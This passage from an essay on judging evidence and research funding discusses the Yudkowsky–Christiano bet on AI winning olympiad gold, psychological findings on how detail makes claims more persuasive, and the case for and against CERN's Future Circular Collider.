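The likelihood ratio for a gold medal is 16/8 = 2, so an onlooker who takes the two probabilities at face value should double the odds on Yudkowsky's view. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favor, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. That result would have been weaker evidence because both men thought a gold medal unlikely.

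But both numbers were guesses about mathematics, and neither man had derived them from his theory of AI progress. Yudkowsky had doubled a forecasting site's estimate, and Christiano described his number as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Christiano also said the contest hardly tested his main claims, because he expected smooth progress in crowded fields and trusted established trends, while few people had invested in proving theorems and the field hardly had a trend.

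One commenter suggested a ratio of about 1.05 instead of 2, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. As a rough illustration, suppose only a fifth of the gap between the two numbers reflected the theories and the rest was personal guesswork. The theories would then have implied about 12.8% and 11.2%, a ratio of 1.14.

| Belief in Yudkowsky's view before the result | After, at face value (ratio 2) | After, discounted (ratio 1.14) |
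|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 11% |
| 30% | 46% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% | 53% |

A judge who began at 30% would fund the theoretical work only if they took the result at face value, which raises L's value from zero to 0.81, just above S. If the judge applies the discount, L is worth 0.14 and S is still much better.

Christiano wrote that a gold medal might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, more than the bet itself would justify. He reasoned that a medal would suggest engineering effort mattered more than the steady scaling of AI models. Such a large update is hard to reconcile with his list of reasons why the bet was weak evidence about continuity.

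The path to the gold medals also looks more like Christiano's picture than Yudkowsky's. An AI system narrowly missed gold one year, and two of the best-funded laboratories reached it the next, with identical scores. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but no single group got far ahead of the others. This too is weak evidence, because neither man had made a prediction about the path, and Yudkowsky had warned in the conversations that people can always draw a smooth line through events afterward.

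One commenter on the bet gave a probability of 30%, higher than either Yudkowsky's or Christiano's, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. Someone who shared Christiano's view that AI progress is continuous but gave gold a 30% chance would have beaten Yudkowsky, having assigned the outcome nearly twice the probability he did. The result is therefore much better evidence that Christiano underestimated AI's progress in mathematics than that AI progress comes in jumps.

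The search for a bet had made an outcome like this likely. Christiano wrote that many other questions bore on the deeper issues, but he and Yudkowsky could not find one on which they disagreed. They needed a question that would have a clear answer within a few years and on which they gave different probabilities. A question could meet those requirements without bearing closely on their main dispute, and the deadline ruled out most of what they disagreed about. McCarthy's chess bet with Levy had a similar weakness, since it tested his timing more than the value of his research.

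### The Riemann hypothesis as a second test

In September 2021 they had also discussed a much harder problem, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Yudkowsky thought that if an AI proved it before AI had much effect on economic growth, the world would look more like his picture than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before the world economy was growing at a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 40% if the world had only about five years left, and 65% if it had longer. They never made a bet on this question.

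A proof that came before rapid growth would have favored Yudkowsky by a ratio of between 1.2 and 2, found by dividing his two figures by Christiano's one third. This assumes that Yudkowsky's figures can stand in for the chance of a proof coming before rapid growth. Multiplying this ratio by the one from the Olympiad would overstate the evidence, because the gold medals gave supporters of either view reason to expect more from AI in mathematics. A later proof is therefore less informative than it looked in 2021. Christiano had also said, a few days after giving his estimate, that such a proof would not surprise him very much. For a formal bet, the two would have had to settle how much human help an automated proof could involve.

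### Concrete claims and the credit they deserve

Each man complained that the other was too vague. Yudkowsky also thought that his concrete scenarios put him at a disadvantage, because readers could easily think of objections to them but found abstract arguments for smooth progress reassuring. Psychologists, however, have often found that details make a claim more convincing even when they should make it less so.

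The best-known evidence comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in July 1982 questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the combination, more than three times as high.

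The invasion may have reminded the second group of a way relations could break down that the first group had overlooked. In that case, the first group's estimate was the worse one. But a judge who hears a detailed story from one side and a bare conclusion from the other will still tend to favor the story, whichever side is right.

Details can also make the speaker seem more reliable. In experiments that Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989, mock jurors gave more weight to an eyewitness who remembered trivial facts about a robbery, such as which snacks a customer had bought. But when Gary Wells and Michael Leippe staged a theft, the witnesses who remembered more about the surroundings were worse at identifying the thief, so jurors who treat such details as a sign of a good memory may be misled.

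A detailed prediction deserves extra credit if it comes true. Suppose one theory gives a 30% chance that an AI will win gold in 2025 by solving exactly five problems, and a rival theory gives it 3%. If it happens, the odds shift tenfold toward the first theory. Before the contest, though, the added detail makes this prediction less likely to be right than the plain claim that an AI will win gold by the end of 2025. Judges therefore make a mistake when they give the extra credit as soon as they hear the prediction.

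This mistake can help either side in an argument over research. The backers of S can describe their next experiment in detail, and a judge may take the detail as evidence that it will work. Their earlier results do count in S's favor, because those have already happened. The proponent of L can tell an equally vivid story in which the pilot leads to a new method and the method to a great discovery. If the story has five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has only about a 33% chance of coming true. A judge can guard against this effect by writing down a probability for the final outcome before hearing either side explain how it would happen.

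## The next particle collider and the case for unknown discoveries

A judge can put a probability on an outcome only if somebody has described it. Particle physicists are asking governments to pay for a machine, but nobody can yet describe its most valuable results, if it produces any. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 with its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) and now wants to build a much larger ring called the Future Circular Collider (FCC). Unlike the physicists who argued for the LHC, those who argue for the FCC can't guarantee that it will lead to a discovery.

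### The guarantee behind the Large Hadron Collider

Before physicists found the Higgs boson, a flaw in their theory guaranteed that there was something left to discover. The theory included the W boson, a heavy particle that carries the weak nuclear force. Chanowitz (2011) explains in *What if there is no Higgs boson?* that unless something gives particles their mass, the theory predicts that two W bosons become ever more likely to collide as their energy rises. At about 2 TeV (trillion electronvolts), the predicted probability passes 100%, which is impossible, so something missing from the theory had to appear at or below roughly that energy.

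Wulzer (2019), in *Behind the Standard Model*, gives a rough version of the calculation. The strength of the interaction grows in proportion to (E/v)², where E is the energy of the collision and v is 0.246 TeV, a constant that physicists had already measured. The theory stops making sense when this reaches about 16π², so the limit is E = 4πv, or about 3 TeV. (Wulzer and Chanowitz use slightly different signs that the theory has failed.)

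The two main possibilities were that a Higgs boson lighter than 1 TeV would stop the growth early, or that heavier unknown particles would stop it later, in which case physicists would see extra pairs of W bosons. The LHC had enough energy to investigate both, so physicists called the argument a "no-lose theorem" and relied on it heavily to justify building the machine.

The LHC could still have found nothing, because a particle can exist without anyone detecting it. *No Higgs at the LHC* (2008) examined ways the LHC might find no sign of anything new, and Chanowitz warned that a light Higgs boson might escape early detection by decaying in unexpected ways. But these doubts were only about detection. Fischer, in *No-Lose Theorems and the Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, argues that such theorems help scientists assess the risk of an investment and agree on an experiment. Physicists who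 disagreed about where mass comes from could all support the LHC.

With a guarantee, a judge also knows what to do after a failure. Physicists expected the top quark to be much lighter than it is, and several colliders failed to find it. Wulzer writes that nobody considered giving up, because a similar theorem showed that the top quark, or something else in its place, had to exist below a known energy. In a search without such a guarantee, repeated failures would have been a reason to stop.

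The discovery of the Higgs boson completed the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, and removed the last useful guarantee that a new collider would find something new. One such guarantee, called a no-lose theorem, remains because the Standard Model can't fully describe gravity. But it only requires something new by about 10¹⁹ GeV, nearly a million billion times the energy of the LHC's collisions.

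### What CERN wants to build

CERN would build the FCC in two stages, in a tunnel 91 kilometers around. The first machine, the FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, from about 2045. The second would collide protons in the same tunnel at up to 100 TeV, which heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (2026) puts at more than seven times the LHC's energy. The second machine would start in the 2070s at the earliest, according to Universe Magazine's *The world’s largest new collider*.

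In May 2026 the CERN Council, which represents the member states, made the FCC-ee its preferred next project, but it has not approved construction. CERN (2026) says the Council aims to decide by 2028, and that the laboratory's management must first find a feasible way to pay for the collider.

CERN estimates that the collider's first stage will cost 15 billion Swiss francs over about 12 years, including the tunnel, the accelerators and four detectors. Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, said the existing budget could cover 65% of this, leaving a gap that Scientific American put at more than 5 billion francs. In *Regrouping for success* (2026), CERN Council president Fountas cites €3 billion in the European Union's draft budget and €860 million in private pledges. Those sums would probably not close the gap, and the €3 billion isn't secure. Euronews reported in *EU budget summit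 collapses as row over money exposes strategy clash* (2026) that the EU's budget talks failed in late November.

### Hossenfelder's objections and the replies

The theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder is the project's best-known critic. On her blog, Backreaction (2019), she compared the FCC with LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves. LIGO cost well under a billion dollars and was built to detect something an established theory predicted. She estimated that the full FCC would cost about twenty times as much and said it had no clear target. In Scientific American's *The World Doesn’t Need a New Gigantic Particle Collider*, she added that running the machine might cost another billion dollars a year. For that price, she wrote, governments could fund an international climate prediction center for ten years.

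Hossenfelder's second objection is that physicists' predictions for the LHC failed. Many theorists expected it to find new particles besides the Higgs boson because, without them, the Higgs boson's mass seemed to depend on an implausibly exact cancellation, a line of reasoning called the naturalness argument. The LHC has found none of those particles, and Hossenfelder tells readers not to trust the same physicists when they say the next machine may find them.

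In *Sabineblogging*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson could not see how this led to Hossenfelder's conclusion, and asked whether the idea was to punish the theorists by withholding an experiment they wanted. She replied in the comments that without the naturalness argument, nobody has a good prediction of what a larger collider would find, so there is no reason to expect it to do more than confirm the Standard Model.

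Her reply goes a little too far. The theorists' record is a good reason to ignore their estimates, but ignoring them leaves the judge with no estimate rather than a low one. The Standard Model's completeness means that nothing new has to appear below 10¹⁹ GeV, but something still could. Aaronson, who described himself as an unqualified outsider, would not put the chance that new phenomena lie just beyond the LHC's reach below about 20% or above about 80%.

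They also disagreed about what else the money could do. Aaronson conceded that a thousand projects costing $20 million each might well teach us more than one collider. But he thought this was the wrong comparison, because when the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, after construction had begun, other areas of physics received none of the money. In Duerr and Fischer's terms, he would ask only the absolute question of whether the collider is worth its cost, while Hossenfelder asks the comparative one.

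The answer probably depends on who provides the money. If CERN doesn't build the FCC, the 65% that would come from its own budget is likely to go to other particle physics or back to the member states, with little going to telescopes. But other research could compete for the EU's €3 billion, so Hossenfelder's comparison is the right one for that part.

Defenders of the FCC often divide its cost by the population. A CERN employee pointed out on Hossenfelder's blog that the laboratory's annual budget comes to about two cappuccinos for each inhabitant of its member states. Hossenfelder answered that the same division makes any expense look small. CERN also promises new technology and training for thousands of young scientists and engineers. Hossenfelder notes that large scientific projects generally bring these benefits, so they are a weak reason to choose this one. Roger Needham had made much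 the same objection to AI researchers who defended their field by citing its side effects.

### Why nobody can describe an unknown discovery

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge. If knowledge really grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could fully state a future discovery and the reasons to believe it would already have made it.

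This makes an exploratory machine hard to defend. If its proponent names a discovery, such as supersymmetric particles, the skeptic can reply that earlier searches failed to find it. Without a named discovery, the judge can't estimate how valuable the result would be or how likely it is. Advocates of the FCC have tried both approaches. In Scientific American's *Which Should Come First in Physics*, Grigoris Panoutsopoulos and Frank Zimmermann wrote that the FCC is not meant to verify any particular theory. They argued that experiments have often led the way, as when Tycho Brahe's measurements enabled Kepler to find the laws of planetary motion. Hossenfelder replied, also in Scientific American, that this was better than inventing theoretical reasons, but that "just do it" doesn't justify spending billions.

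Popper's argument shows only that nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance. People can still sometimes know that there is something to discover, as physicists did from the no-lose theorem. They can also estimate how often a certain kind of search succeeds. An oil company can't say which of its next hundred wells will strike oil, but it can make a reasonable guess at how many will.

Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it also helps the proponents, but only up to a point. Both sides accept the Standard Model as far as anyone has tested it. People can support the FCC without accepting supersymmetry, and Hossenfelder can oppose it without showing that supersymmetry is false, so their dispute is entirely about pursuit. Fischer describes a similar reading of Copernicus, who had no finished rival to Ptolemy's astronomy. On that reading, Copernicus judged that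 further revisions were unlikely to make the old system both simpler and more accurate, and that a fresh start might do better.

But Copernicus had an idea to work on, and Laudan was writing about theories and the research traditions they belong to, whereas a machine that could find anything isn't tied to a theory. Laudan's test for whether a tradition is worth pursuing is how fast it has recently been solving problems. The search for physics beyond the Standard Model does poorly on that test by Hossenfelder's account, in which experiments since the 1970s have only confirmed theories that already existed. Slow progress in theory may be a reason for more experiments, as a defender could reply, but it doesn't show which ones to run.

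### Ranking the unexplored directions

One reader of Hossenfelder's blog agreed that the FCC was wasteful and unlikely to find anything new, but insisted that scientists still have to look. She answered that the question was where to look. Another reader proposed that CERN instead build a detector to study particle collisions at distances of nanometers or less, but admitted that no theory yet suggested there was anything to see. If "we cannot say what we would find" were a sufficient reason to look, it would support this detector, and every other untried experiment, as strongly as the FCC.

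The judge therefore needs some way to rank the possibilities, such as the record of similar searches. In *A Case for Future Lepton Colliders*, Craig (2017) writes that more or less every past advance in energy or precision led to the discovery of a new fundamental particle. Aaronson likewise knew of no case in which physicists had greatly raised the energy and learned nothing. Hossenfelder answered that there had always been a missing piece to look for, and now there isn't. In her book review *Quark of Habit*, she wrote that some searches come to an end, giving the example that we have already discovered all the continents.

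The estimated chance of a discovery depends heavily on which earlier searches count as similar. If a kind of search has succeeded s times in n attempts, and the judge had no opinion beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2). If there were eight earlier searches and all of them succeeded, the chance is 9/10. But if the judge counts only searches made when no piece was known to be missing, and there were none, the chance is 1/2, which is the formula's starting value before any evidence.

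The record isn't quite as one-sided as Hossenfelder suggests. No established theory required the tau, a heavy relative of the electron, when physicists at Stanford discovered it in the 1970s. The LHC's discovery of the Higgs boson, however, is poor evidence for exploration, because the no-lose theorem had made some discovery almost certain. The LHC has so far found no other new fundamental particle. Examples such as Brahe are also weak evidence, because historians remember the explorations that changed science and few people write about the instruments that found nothing.

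The judge could also consider how much new energy range each machine would cover. Suppose that new physics first appears somewhere between the LHC's energy and 10¹⁹ GeV, and that each of the roughly 15 tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to contain it. Going from the LHC's 13.6 TeV to 100 TeV covers 0.87 of a step, so the chance of reaching something new would be about 6%. The LHC itself reached about seven times the energy of its American predecessor, the Tevatron. By this measure its chance would have been almost the same, but the no-lose theorem made a discovery nearly certain.

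The 6% is only an illustration, because the assumption behind it is disputable. Someone who still believes in naturalness would expect new particles at nearby energies, while Hossenfelder thinks it most plausible that there is nothing new until the far end of the range. The figure also doesn't account for how much of the range a collider can explore, since each proton's energy is shared among its parts.

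The FCC-ee would not reach higher energies than the LHC. Its advantage is precision, which needs a different measure. Wulzer explains that particles too heavy to produce can still slightly alter measurements at lower energies, and that these effects are typically inversely proportional to the square of the particles' mass. CERN's last electron-positron collider, LEP, recorded about 17 million Z bosons, which are close relatives of the W boson. The FCC-ee would make some 6 trillion, about 350,000 times as many. Random error falls with the square root of the number of events, so it would be about 600 times smaller, and the measurements could reveal particles up to about 24 times heavier. The real gain would be smaller because instruments and theoretical calculations also have errors, and some new particles might not affect these measurements at all.

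Breadth is another reason to prefer colliders. Aaronson argues that higher energies test hundreds or thousands of ideas at once. Hossenfelder recommends cheaper precision experiments, such as those on the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, but one of her readers objected that each is sensitive only to certain kinds of new physics. Fischer, in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, agrees that the judge should assess the whole facility, since a good one usually addresses several questions and past successes can strengthen its case. Breadth favors colliders over the reader's proposed detector, but it doesn't settle the choice between one collider and a collection of smaller experiments, which can also be broad.

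Some of the FCC's supporters also say that finding nothing would be informative. Aaronson thought an empty result would be a strong reason not to build the next, even more expensive collider. That would be useful to people who otherwise intend to build that collider, but a judge who is ready to stop now can save its cost without paying for the FCC first.

### Turning exploration into deliverables

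CERN's official case relies much more on what the FCC-ee is sure to produce. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) gives the expected numbers for a 15-year program.

| Particles | Expected number |
|---|---|
| Z bosons | 6 trillion |
| Pairs of W bosons | 240 million |
| Higgs bosons | 2.7 million |
| Pairs of top quarks | 2 million |

These are good deliverables because accepted theory predicts how often each particle appears at a given energy, so outside experts can check the figures now and anyone can compare them with the results later. They also partly address a complaint from a commenter on Aaronson's blog, who said that applicants in their own field needed preliminary data for grants worth about 0.002% of the collider's price. CERN has preliminary evidence that the machine would work, but none that it would lead to any discoveries.

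A judge can check whether a collider delivers its promised measurements, but people want the collider mainly for possible unknown discoveries, which are worth much more. If the case rests on the measurements, a skeptic can ask whether they are worth 15 billion francs. Hossenfelder describes them as putting the next digit on some constants. The proponent can answer that an unexpected digit might reveal new physics, but that argument again depends on a discovery whose probability is unknown.

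Some proponents have tried to promise discovery itself. The blog post *Do Particle Physicists Continue to Make Empty Promises?* quotes a claim that dark matter, the invisible material that seems to make up most of the matter in the universe, is "a good example of a guaranteed result". The reasoning is that a 100 TeV proton collider would conclusively test for one kind of dark matter particle. Hossenfelder objected, and the post's author agreed with her. Such a test would guarantee an answer, but it may well not find the particle. The no-lose theorem for the LHC was much stronger, because both of its main outcomes were discoveries. The dark matter claim also concerns the second machine, which the Council will not vote on in 2028.

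A demand for deliverables can affect which project a laboratory proposes, but the order of the two planned colliders is only weak evidence that the burden of proof has distorted the choice. The FCC-ee, which has firm numbers, comes first, while the proton collider, which would explore higher energies directly, has to wait until the 2070s. A judge who wanted checkable evidence would favor this order, but Scientific American's *Who Will Build the Next Giant Particle Collider?* also explains that the technology for the high-energy machine isn't ready.

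Deliverables do have an advantage over vague promises, because people can check whether they were met. If the FCC-ee produced only half the Higgs bosons that CERN had promised, the shortfall would be obvious. A proposal can't fail if any outcome would count as a success, and an earlier section showed why a judge should be wary of promises that carry no risk for the people making them.

### A pilot that costs 15 billion francs

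The two stages of the FCC resemble those of the long shot L in the running example. The FCC-ee would be the pilot, and an unexpected measurement would be the promising sign. *A new Higgs effective field theory and the new no-lose theorem* (2021) shows that if a future collider found the Higgs boson interacting with other particles differently from what the Standard Model predicts, physicists could calculate a maximum energy for whatever was causing the difference. The next machine would then have a target, as the LHC did.

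L is worth starting because its pilot costs only 1 of a total of 6. If the pilot costs c and the total stays at 6, L is worth

−c + 0.1 × (50 − (6 − c)) = 4.4 − 0.9c.

This is 3.5 when c is 1, but only 0.8 when c is 4, the same as the steady project S. The comparison is actually worse, because a judge with 4 to spend could fund four projects like S, if there were that many, for a total of 3.2.

A collider project also has few good stopping points, because an unfinished collider produces no data. The United States got little physics from the money it spent on the Superconducting Super Collider before Congress cancelled it. CERN cannot save much by starting small, either. Nikhef's *European strategy for particle physics delivers recommendations* describes a reduced FCC-ee with two detectors instead of four, weaker beams and no top quark research. It would cost only about 15% less, because CERN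 would still have to dig the tunnel.

CERN has already paid for one pilot, a feasibility study that cost 113 million francs, less than 1% of the price of the FCC-ee. The study helped CERN learn about the geology, design and cost. But it could not change anyone's estimate of whether there are new particles to find, which is the uncertainty that matters most for the option value.

The upgraded LHC may be a better pilot. CERN plans to run it until 2041 whatever happens to the FCC, and its measurements of the Higgs boson could reveal a deviation for no extra money. If the Council votes in 2028, it will do so before most of those measurements exist. Hossenfelder would wait for such evidence and for new technology that might make colliders smaller and cheaper. But Physics Today reports that CERN wants a decision by 2028 to avoid a long gap between the two machines, and a laboratory that goes many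 years without a collider may lose the people who know how to build one. The case for voting in 2028 therefore depends on whether that loss would outweigh the value of seeing the LHC's results first. CERN could estimate the loss much more easily than the chance of an unknown discovery.
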